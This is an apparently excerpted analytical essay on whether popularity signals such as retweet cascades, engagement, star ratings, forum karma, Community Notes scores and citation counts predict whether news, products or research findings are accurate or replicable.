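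However, a claim's popularity depends on the number of its cascades as well as their size. A true story was more likely than a false one to have over 1,000 separate cascades, which happens when many people post it independently. Vosoughi and colleagues also mention an earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook, in which true rumors received more shares each than false ones. They give it less weight because it was smaller and ended before false news became more common.

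Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalyzed the Twitter data. Vosoughi and colleagues had reported that false stories reached more people and spread more deeply (through longer chains of retweets) and more broadly. But cascades that reach more people are usually deeper and broader anyway. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape almost vanished, though the difference in size remained.

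In slides titled *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains this with a simple model of an epidemic. For a disease to infect exactly four people, starting with one, it must be passed on three times, and all four must then recover. A more infectious disease causes large outbreaks more often. But among outbreaks of exactly four people, infectiousness doesn't change how often the disease passes along a chain or spreads out from one person. False news seems to be more infectious than true news but to spread in the same way. Someone who knows how many people shared a story would therefore learn almost nothing more about its truth from the path it took. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander argues that if platforms flagged stories with long chains, they would slow true and false news equally.

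### Who chose the stories

A more serious problem is that fact-checkers don't pick stories at random. They have little reason to investigate a routine report that nobody disputes, so the true stories in the Twitter data are an unusual selection. Vosoughi and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking three students to check 13,240 other cascades that no fact-checking organization had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But an algorithm had detected the rumors the students checked, so this second sample may also have missed much ordinary news.

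The result can reverse depending on who does the fact-checking. Through a program first called Birdwatch, Twitter (now X) lets volunteers attach notes to posts they consider misleading. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) found that among posts the volunteers had assessed, misleading ones received about 37% fewer retweets than the others. This may be partly because volunteers tend to check influential accounts, while professionals more often check less influential ones. But that can't fully explain the result, because *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found the same pattern after adjusting for the author's influence.

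The setting also matters. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers* (2025) compared accurate and inaccurate threads about vaccines on a Taiwanese forum. Users reposted 15.9% of the accurate threads at least once, compared with 10.3% of the inaccurate ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so learning that a thread was reposted would raise a 50% belief that it is accurate to about 61%. But the average number of reposts was nearly the same for both groups, so the result depends on whether one counts reposted threads or total reposts.

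Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, avoided the fact-checkers' selection by collecting every post on seven platforms from January 2024 that linked to a news site, more than 10 million in all. They judged quality by site rather than by story, using ratings of 11,520 sites that combined the opinions of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each user's posts only with the same user's other posts, so the results couldn't be due to some people having more followers or writing catchier posts.

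On all seven platforms, lower-quality links attracted more likes and shares, but the difference between the worst sites and the best was small, at roughly 7%. The gap is much larger when outlets are compared with one another. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per Facebook post, compared with 915 for high-quality outlets. The outlets also differ in audience and subject, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of quality.

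Links to reliable sites were also far more common in Mosleh and colleagues' data. If 90 of every 100 news links went to reliable sites and the other ten each attracted 7% more engagement, the unreliable sites would receive 10.6% of all likes and shares, instead of 10%. Most popular news links would still lead to reliable sites, even though each unreliable link attracted more engagement.

Site ratings would not have helped readers spot either error. Respected publications recommended *Empire of AI*, and the drone story came from a respected society.

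### How platforms turn reactions into reach

People may prefer to share low-quality news, or platforms may push it at them. X published its recommendation code in 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the system to examine this. For each post, the system predicts how likely a user is to take actions such as liking, sharing or replying. It multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the 2023 version, the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5. Because the score is a sum, enough expected likes and retweets can make up for a lack of expected replies.

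Li and Gao then looked at tweets about the 2024 US election. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for those linking to low-credibility sites and 46% for those linking to high-credibility sites. The mix of reactions may therefore be more informative than the total, although heated arguments also produce replies. In simulations, changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of low-credibility posts, but holding back a post until the system predicted enough replies and quotes reduced it substantially. The simulations involved no real users, so it is uncertain how people would respond to such a rule.

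Algorithms are unlikely to be the whole cause. Mosleh and colleagues found a particularly strong preference for low-quality links on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order.

Readers don't necessarily take high engagement figures as proof, either. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) describes an experiment that showed people news headlines with no engagement figures or with low, medium or high ones. Across some 21,000 ratings, the figures had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were. Popularity can still shape beliefs by affecting which claims people see.

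### Corrections as a signal about an author

Published corrections are a signal of reliability, but they are hard to interpret. A correction shows that the author made at least one mistake, but the number of corrections also depends on how many people looked for mistakes and how willing the author is to admit them. Suppose one author makes two errors in a book and corrects both, while another makes ten and corrects one. A reader who counts corrections would trust the second author more, even though that author made more errors. An author with no corrections may be careful, little read or unwilling to admit mistakes.

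How an author responds to a well-supported challenge is more informative. In her first reply, Hao explained how she got the number and promised to ask the water authority again, but she did not concede the error, even though it had already been shown by simple division. Readers disagreed about whether she was being diligent or evasive. A month later she published the new wording and the full calculation, credited Masley, and accepted that a basic check of the numbers would have prevented the mistake. Masley praised her for this, though he still disagreed with parts of the chapter.

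That response is good evidence that Hao will fix an error once someone demonstrates it. It is weaker evidence about passages nobody has checked, since the water figures had looked equally sound until November. The size of the error doesn't settle the accuracy of the rest of the book either, because Masley looked for problems in the passages about water, which are not a random sample of the book's claims.

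The speed of a correction matters because attention comes early. The aeronautical society corrected its report within days of the story spreading, and Jalopnik followed up its own earlier coverage with *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. Hao's correction came seven months after publication, and copies already sold still contain the old sentence.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) followed 237,677 cascades on X that volunteers had fact-checked. Showing users a correction beside a misleading post reduced its further spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that its author would delete it. But the corrections often arrived after the post's fastest spread. A large share count may therefore consist mostly of shares made before anyone had pointed out the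 error.

### A bestseller that nobody can fact-check yet

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was, like Hao's book, a 2025 bestseller about AI. Its central claim is that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, everyone on Earth will die. A fact-checker can look up the events and experiments that the book cites, but can't check its conclusion against a record such as a water bill or with a source such as an Air Force spokesperson.

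The claim can be tested only if someone builds such a system, and people would see that it was wrong if humanity lived on alongside the system. For now, the authors' willingness to correct mistakes mainly helps readers judge the book's factual statements. Even if all of those statements are accurate, readers still have to decide whether the argument from them to human extinction is sound.

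## Star ratings, and crowds asked to judge accuracy

Sales and share counts show that people bought or shared something, but not why. A star rating is an explicit judgment, so it might be a better guide. Amazon ratings of nutrition books did not correlate with expert scores, but that finding came from only 18 titles. Consumer products allow a much larger test, because a laboratory can measure how well a smoke alarm or a bike helmet works.

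### Star ratings against laboratory tests

*Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average Amazon ratings with test scores from the magazine Consumer Reports for 1,272 products in 120 categories. In the University of Colorado Boulder's announcement, *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*, de Langhe says that a product with a higher user rating than another has a 57% chance of also performing better in tests. This measure is closely related to the AUC, where 50% is equivalent to guessing at random.

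The ratings also did not predict resale prices. De Langhe argues that they should have if they measured quality, because reliable products hold their value better.

The result is weak partly because many averages rest on too few ratings. Suppose a product's ratings typically vary by one star around their average. If two products have 25 ratings each, the gap between their averages has a standard error of about 0.28 stars, so a difference between 4.4 and 4.2 stars means very little. With 400 ratings each, the standard error falls to 0.07. The Fiscal Times reports that ratings tracked the test scores better for products with more raters. But shoppers in experiments by de Langhe and colleagues relied on the average just as heavily when it came from few ratings.

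More ratings can't remove a bias that the raters share. Among products with equal test scores, those that were more expensive or from premium brands had higher ratings. Price tracked the test scores better than star ratings did.

Newer experiments found that a high price can also lower ratings. ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds* describes six studies by Zeng and co-authors, in which people rated items they had used, such as power banks and projectors. They were more critical of the expensive ones because they were judging value for money. People who read the ratings didn't allow for this and underestimated the expensive products. The two sets of results may differ because the products or raters differed, but in both cases the stars mix quality with price in a way the reader can't see.

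It also matters who is allowed to post a rating. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could then post one, with those on Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, they found that independent hotels, which gain more from faking reviews than chains do, had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia than chains had.

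### Whether test performance is the right standard

The comparison with Consumer Reports drew several published objections. Simonson, a marketing researcher at Stanford, asked whether objective performance matters to shoppers. Simonson also argued that reviews often help people estimate quality, that few people consult Consumer Reports, and that the conclusions were overstated. Winer and Fader thought the results neither insightful nor important, and Kozinets pointed out that they covered only a small part of what consumers experience.

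In *Star wars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) conceded Kozinets's point but maintained that performance does matter and that Winer and Fader had misunderstood their goal. De Langhe and colleagues claimed that shoppers trust ratings as a guide to performance more than they should. More than 70% of their participants said they used ratings and reviews to judge durability, reliability, safety and performance.

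Simonson's objection is reasonable for a novel or a restaurant, where buyers mostly want enjoyment. It is much weaker for a smoke alarm, and weaker still for a factual claim about AI, because a reader who wants to know whether the claim is true gains little from learning that others enjoyed it.

*Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) replicated the poor correlation between ratings and test scores, so the result doesn't depend on one team's analysis. But both teams treated Consumer Reports scores as correct, and any errors in those scores would weaken the correlation in both studies.

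### What one early vote can do

Shoppers and forum users usually see other people's ratings before adding their own. If a highly rated comment collects more votes, the comment may be good, or the earlier votes may have swayed later voters. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor separated these two explanations in *Social influence bias* (2013) by casting votes at random.

The researchers worked with a news site, which they couldn't name, where users voted comments up or down according to how much they enjoyed them. Over five months, new comments (101,281 in total, according to MIT News) received one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or nothing. The next person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32% more likely to vote for it than for an untouched one. Final scores for these upvoted comments were 25% higher on average, or about half a point, since the site's average score was only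 1.9. But the comments were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, at the top of the range.

A false downvote had no lasting effect. It attracted some further downvotes, but more people voted the comment back up. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the artificial votes didn't noticeably change what kind of person voted, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions. Upvotes attracted further upvotes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not detectably on those about economics, IT or general news.

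Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, a site where users submit and rank links, but got different results. Their program voted at random on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments and recorded the scores four days later. One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but did not reliably raise a comment's. One downvote lowered a post's score by 5% and a comment's by 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues had seen.

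The sites' rules may explain the difference. Reddit ranks comments by score and by default shows only the top 200, so a downvoted comment can disappear before other users can upvote it. The site in the earlier experiment did not sort comments by popularity. In 2013, Reddit introduced a partial remedy by letting moderators hide comment scores for a period after posting.

These effects are large enough to reorder posts with similar scores, but they are far smaller than the gap between an ignored post and a famous one, so a very high score isn't just luck. Nobody checked whether the comments were true, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the original scores tracked accuracy.

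### Scores on forums that debate AI risk

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum host much of the public debate about AI risk, and both rank posts by karma, a score based on users' votes. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the 2013 experiment, says that herding could be worse on LessWrong because the site sorts comments by popularity.

LessWrong also offers a rare way to check its karma scores, because its users reassess older posts each year, after the first excitement has passed. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* explains that a voter can mark a post as good (1 point), important (4) or extremely important (9), and that the site scales down the votes of anyone who spends more than 500 points. For about 75 posts in the first review, which covered 2018, the correlation between karma and the review vote was 0.36, or 0.43 without one post that users had heavily downvoted because of its author.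 A rougher comparison of rankings on the Effective Altruism Forum, using a vote on the best posts of its first decade, gave a correlation of 0.47.

Karma therefore modestly predicts what the same community will value later. The true relationship could be stronger, because only nominated posts reached the LessWrong vote, which narrows the range of posts compared. It could also be weaker, because people vote for posts they have read, and high karma attracts readers. More importantly, voters in the review judge whether a post was good or important, not whether its claims were true, so a mistaken argument that most of the community accepts could do well in both votes.

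### Asking people whether an article is true

Crowds do much better when asked directly about accuracy. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles whose headline or opening made a factual claim, chosen from articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged as widely shared, possibly misleading, or about civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. Separately, 1,128 Americans recruited online each read the headlines and opening sentences of 20 articles and rated their accuracy, taking about 36 seconds per article.

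The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49% of the articles, and their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62. Allen and colleagues used that correlation as the standard for the crowd. They formed groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and averaged each group's ratings. When the raters could see who had published an article, the average rating from eight people correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average from 22 people correlated at 0.66.

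The comparison is slightly biased in the crowd's favor, because an average of three experts' scores contains less random error than one expert's score and is easier to agree with. If three fact-checkers correlate at 0.62 with each other, a fourth equally good one would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. By this estimate, 22 laypeople come close to one professional but don't outperform them. The laypeople did no research, and ten raters cost about 90 cents per article.

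A crowd of 26 raters who could see the publisher separated true articles from the rest with an AUC of 0.86. The AUC was at least 0.90 for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and below 0.80 for those on which they disagreed.

The question raters were asked explains only part of the contrast with the 57% for Amazon ratings. Products in one category may differ less than true and false articles do. Allen and colleagues also assigned articles at random, balanced the groups politically and collected each person's answer separately, so nobody could follow an earlier vote or seek out a favorite cause to support. The political balance may matter less than expected, because a crowd made up only of Democrats was not significantly better than a mixed one, even though Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did.

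Individual raters were often wrong. Averaging works because people's different mistakes partly cancel out, but it preserves any mistake that most of them share. That limits how far the result applies to AI. Laypeople may be able to spot an implausible headline about a data center, but they have little basis for judging whether an experiment showed that a model deceived its testers. Naming the publisher helped the crowd a little in this study, but it would not have exposed the drone story.

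### How Community Notes combines ratings

Community Notes, the volunteer program on X that began as Birdwatch, can't assign posts to people at random. Its contributors choose which posts to annotate, and other contributors choose which notes to rate as helpful or unhelpful. An early version simply displayed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, which a large group with one viewpoint could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. The algorithm predicts each rating, on a scale where 1 is helpful and 0 is unhelpful, as

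predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient a particular rater is. The rater's position on a line of viewpoints is f_u, and the note's position on the same line is f_n. Their product raises the prediction if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The last term, i_n, is the note's remaining helpfulness after accounting for leniency and shared viewpoint. X uses this number to decide whether to show the note.

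The algorithm estimates all the values together, without data on who is on the left or the right. It fits its predictions to the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors, so the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint wherever it can.

As a toy example of the effect, suppose two camps of raters have f_u at +1 and −1, and the general tendency and leniency add up to 0.3 for everyone. Forty people rate each of two notes.

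| | Helpful ratings, camp +1 | Helpful ratings, camp −1 | Helpful overall | Viewpoint (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 90% | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Note B | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 0.41 |

Without the penalties, simple algebra gives the scores. Camp +1 rates note A at 1, which is 0.7 above the baseline of 0.3, so i_n + f_n = 0.7. Camp −1 rates it at 0, so i_n − f_n = −0.3. These give i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5. Both camps rate note B at 0.8 on average, which is 0.5 above the baseline, so i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.

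The penalties then pull the scores toward zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the current penalty on i_n has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that show no helpfulness. Note B's score becomes 0.5 × 40/49, or 0.41, and note A's falls to 0.16. The threshold for display is 0.40, so X would show note B and hold back note A. Under the old 84% rule, X would have shown note A and held back note B.

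The full procedure in 2022 had four steps:

1. Remove raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
2. Fit the equation and give each note a provisional label: helpful at 0.40 or above, not helpful at −0.08 or below, and "needs more ratings" in between.
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes.
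4. Fit the equation again to the remaining ratings and assign the final labels.

The third step removed about half of the raters. It protects the system from careless or hostile users, but it can also exclude people who were right when most others were wrong. X has since added more conditions. One requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5, which note A would also fail.

Wojcik and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys that showed people misleading tweets with or without a note. People who saw notes chosen by the old voting rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, no better than for notes in general. Notes chosen by the new type of algorithm reduced agreement by 41%. However, the team had used that survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. In a later survey with new tweets, the reduction was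 26%. The surveys measured whether notes changed minds in the intended direction, without an independent check of each note's accuracy.

### How accurate, fast and common the notes are

Direct checks of accuracy are encouraging but narrow. Laprevotte cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that contributors often rely on professional fact-checkers. A note that agrees with a fact-check may therefore only be repeating it.

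X users often ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether a post is true, which makes a larger comparison possible. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 51% of those true. A displayed note accompanied 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true.

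If Grok's verdicts are correct, a displayed note has a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 in favor of the post being false. It would raise a 50% probability of falsehood to about 81%, which makes it a much stronger signal than share counts. The absence of a note provides almost no evidence, since it would lower the same probability only to about 49%.

Grok's verdicts are an imperfect standard. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, they matched a professional fact-checker's on 58% of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59%. Random errors by Grok would make the notes look less informative than they are, but Grok may have read some of the notes before answering, which would make them look more informative.

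Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed note, and nobody had written one for 84% of them. Of the 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or about 11%. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, reported publishing 6%. Since July 2025, X has also let people submit notes written by their own AI systems, but human contributors still have to rate them.

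Published notes also appear late, on average 26 hours after the post, according to research that Laprevotte cites. Historically, about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time a note appeared.

The penalty that keeps out poorly supported notes causes some of the delay. In the toy example, ten ratings with the same 80% support from each camp would give note B a score of only 0.26, and it would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined 529,847 real notes that met every condition except the score threshold in a reconstruction of the algorithm. About a third would have reached the threshold if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Many never did, because raters had stopped rating them. Among the older notes in this position, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

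Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X has already published. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, and the notes that both systems chose would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Randomly selected raters found the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's current system chose, though less helpful than X's published notes overall. The rule would also be easier to abuse, as five established accounts in simulated attacks could get 18% of targeted notes published, compared with 4% under the current system.

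Even a faster system would only mark posts as misleading. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but X's rules don't allow the note to appear under the post. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts. A true but surprising report of an AI system's behavior therefore can't get a visible note confirming it, however many raters with opposing views agree that it's true.

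### Disagreements that don't follow party lines

The rule rewards agreement between opposed raters only if the algorithm can tell that they are opposed. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues placed viewpoints on a single line because their data were sparse and a second line barely improved the predictions. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) repeated the analysis with 212.9 million ratings and found that a second line now helps to predict ratings the model hasn't seen. The first line corresponds to left and right in politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and major news outlets.

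Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 72% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 12% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a one-line model can't detect when a note appeals to both people who trust institutions and people who don't, if they share the same politics.

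This could matter for claims about AI risk if people divide over them by how much they trust AI companies or scientists rather than by party. The algorithm may then treat two groups that deeply disagree as one camp. It could miss a note that both groups accept, or publish one that has convinced Democrats and Republicans who already agreed about AI.

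## Citation counts and whether findings replicate

Scientists who cite a paper usually know its subject far better than the volunteers who rate notes on X, so citations might be more informative than those ratings. Universities treat citations as informative when they use citation counts to decide whom to promote. Psychologists and economists have repeated hundreds of published studies with new data, so they can test whether highly cited findings are more likely to replicate.

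### How often findings replicate

The broadest set of replications comes from SCORE, which was funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026. Zimmer (2026) traces the idea to Adam Russell, then a DARPA program manager, who wanted something like a credit score for research findings. In *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed*, Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science told Brown (2026) that the indicators people use today, such as whether a paper passed peer review, are simplistic.

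*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. When each paper is counted once, 49.3% replicated, meaning that new data gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 9.7% gave a significant result with an opposing pattern, and 40.4% showed no effect.

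Measured as a correlation, the median effect also fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A typical effect therefore went from explaining about 6% of the variation (the square of the correlation) to 1%. Small samples can't account for most of the failures, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Some shrinkage would occur even if every original team had worked carefully, because SCORE selected only positive results, some of which overestimate the effect by chance.

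The replication rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect falls inside the replication's confidence interval. The highest rate comes from pooling the old and new data, so the original evidence counts toward its own replication.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on political behavior that showed people President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country.

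Roughly half of papers like these replicate, so a good signal could predict which ones do much better than guessing.

### Failed findings with more citations

The best-known comparison, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021), suggests that papers that fail to replicate receive more citations than those that replicate. It used three earlier replication projects, which covered psychology journals, economics journals, and the general journals Nature and Science. It included only papers for which researchers had also bet on the replication outcome in a prediction market, which left 80 papers, 40 of which had failed to replicate.

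| | Papers | Failed to replicate | Later citations that acknowledge the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 41 | 25 | 12% |
| Economics | 18 | 7 | 9% |
| Nature and Science | 21 | 8 | 15% |

By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more Google Scholar citations than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Over the same period, the average paper in Nature or Science collected about 40 citations a year, and the average paper in the psychology journals collected three to six. The gap was largest for Nature and Science, at about 300 citations according to UC San Diego's press release *A New Replication Crisis*, but the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant.

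The citation gap existed before anyone published the replications, and it did not close afterwards. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of the papers that cited the failed studies after the failures became public acknowledged the failure or mentioned conflicting evidence. Papers that cited failed work averaged 25.6 citations of their own, compared with 23.7 for papers that cited work that replicated.

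Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journal reviewers relax their standards when a result is interesting. They note that specialists betting in prediction markets had foreseen many of the replication failures. Reviewers are specialists too, so they presumably had similar doubts about these papers and recommended them anyway. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy mention registered reports as a remedy, in which a journal reviews a study's design before the researchers collect data and so can't favor an exciting result.

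They acknowledge that they could not test this explanation. A simpler one is that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more citations. Even if reviewers applied the same standard to every paper, more of the surprising results they accepted would be false, because a surprising claim needs stronger evidence to be equally reliable.

### How 16 more citations became 16 times more

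The paper ambiguously describes papers that failed to replicate as "cited almost 16 times more per year", meaning that they received almost 16 additional citations per year. UC San Diego's press release said that papers that cannot be replicated are cited "153 times more". ScienceAlert then reported that failed studies were 153 times more likely to be cited.

Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’* correctly reported the yearly citation gap as 16. But it gave the gap for Nature and Science as 38 to 44 citations a year. Those figures are the two journals' impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite an average article.

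A ratio would have been clearer. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) reports that papers in the three projects averaged 438 citations. If the 80 papers had about the same average, the half that failed to replicate received around 515 citations each and the other half around 360. The first group was therefore cited about 1.4 times as much, not 153 times. Simple arithmetic would have exposed this error, as it would have with the water figure in *Empire of AI*.

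### Whether the gap is real

One criticism of the study is that it sorts papers into two groups by whether the replication reached statistical significance. A single replication can miss a real effect, and a result just short of the threshold barely differs from one just past it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a continuous measure, the size of the effect in the replication relative to the original. Papers whose effects replicated at full size had 85 fewer citations than papers whose replications found no effect, and this smaller gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

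The way journals select papers could also explain the gap. Suppose a journal receives 400 submissions, 100 in each of four groups: interesting and sound, interesting and unsound, dull and sound, dull and unsound. Interesting submissions are then as likely to be sound as dull ones. The journal accepts every interesting paper, but dull papers only if they are sound. Half of the 200 interesting papers it publishes are sound, compared with all 100 of the dull ones. Readers would correctly conclude that the journal's interesting papers are less reliable than its dull ones, but they would be wrong to assume the same of research in general.

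Serra-Garcia and Gneezy propose this trade-off, which limits their result to prestigious journals. The result doesn't cover a comparison between a famous paper in Science and an ignored one in a minor journal.

Raff went further and disputed that failed papers have more citations at all. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the standard Poisson model for counts, which assumes that the variance equals the mean, but in these data the mean is 438 and the variance is 504,639. Raff fitted six simple models, varying the statistical method, the citation database and whether to include medical replications. None showed more citations for failed papers. Some showed no relationship, and others showed more citations for papers that replicated.

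Raff's criticism has two weaknesses. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which largely protect a Poisson model's conclusions from excess variance. The two analyses also covered different sets of papers. Raff had data on 139 studies and couldn't determine why the original analysis had only 80. According to its methods section, the original analysis left out psychology studies without a prediction market, and adding them back brings the total to 139. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say their result was similar when they included nearly all of those studies, so the difference in samples doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

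The spread of the data helps explain why the result is so unstable. A variance of 504,639 means a standard deviation of about 710 citations. If the 80 papers vary that much, a plain comparison of two groups of 40 has a standard error of about 159, which is larger than the gap. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy got a more precise estimate by comparing papers within each project, but a few famous papers could still strongly influence it.

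Raff then modeled the relationship between citations and replication separately for each field, using year-by-year citation counts. There was no clear relationship in psychology, economics or social science, but in medicine, papers that replicated had more citations.

### What larger samples show

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined 190 replication attempts, mostly in psychology, of which 80 (42%) succeeded. In their simplest model, an average paper's estimated chance of replicating rises from 42% to about 46% with ten times as many citations. The plausible range for the 46% estimate is 34% to 58%, so the chance of replicating could be slightly lower, unchanged, or moderately higher for more heavily cited papers.

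Dougherty and Horne's fuller model, which compared papers with similar numbers of authors in journals of similar standing, gave a more positive estimate of the link between citations and replication. In that model, ten times as many citations would raise the chance of replication to about 56%, with a plausible range from just under 42% to 69%. Dougherty and Horne concluded that, in both models, the data favored there being no relationship. That conclusion depends partly on how large an effect they considered likely beforehand, and a modest positive relationship remains possible.

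There was weak evidence that papers in journals with higher impact factors were less likely to replicate. Results that researchers had rated as surprising also replicated less often, which fits the simpler explanation for the citation gap that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found.

Dougherty and Horne also checked a much larger set of 45,144 articles for a different kind of error. A program called statcheck recalculated 667,208 statistical results from the numbers printed beside them. About one article in eight contained at least one error that changed whether a result counted as significant, and most of these errors turned a non-significant result into a significant one. Articles with such an error averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for those without. After adjusting for the number of tests, the year and the area of psychology, the relationship between citations and errors disappeared. Articles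 in journals with higher impact factors contained somewhat fewer errors.

About half of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's papers and about half of Dougherty and Horne's replications come from the same psychology project, so agreement or disagreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were separate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that the psychology project on its own shows only a small, non-significant gap. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, a 2020 paper about which studies are worth repeating, also concluded that citations in psychology do not predict replicability.

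In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared SCORE's three repeatability checks (reproducibility, robustness and replicability) with other possible signs of credibility. The median absolute correlation was 0.08, with a range of 0.01 to 0.55. If none of the signs had any value, chance alone would produce a median of about 0.05 across 164 papers. The abstract doesn't list the signs, so the 0.08 isn't an estimate for citations, but it does make it less likely that some easily read feature of a paper is a strong general guide to repeatability.

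Even the three repeatability checks agreed poorly with each other, with correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably distorted, because the researchers chose papers for the robustness check partly based on whether their results had reproduced. Predictions by people and machines tracked replicability somewhat better than the other signs did, with a median correlation of 0.23.

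The evidence supports a near-zero correlation between citation counts and replication in psychology and the social sciences. The evidence for a negative correlation comes mainly from 80 papers in prestigious journals, and the correlation weakens or disappears in other analyses of overlapping data. The relationship may be different in medicine, but there is less evidence for that. A reader who knows only that a social science paper has many citations should put its chance of replicating close to the base rate of about 50%.

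### Citations after a failed replication

Citation counts would become more informative over time if researchers stopped citing findings that failed to replicate. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate, publishing their results in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

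That 3% and the 12% in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study measure different things. Von Hippel counted articles that cited the replication itself. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy looked only at citations of studies that failed to replicate, and counted any mention of a failure or of mixed evidence, whatever its source.

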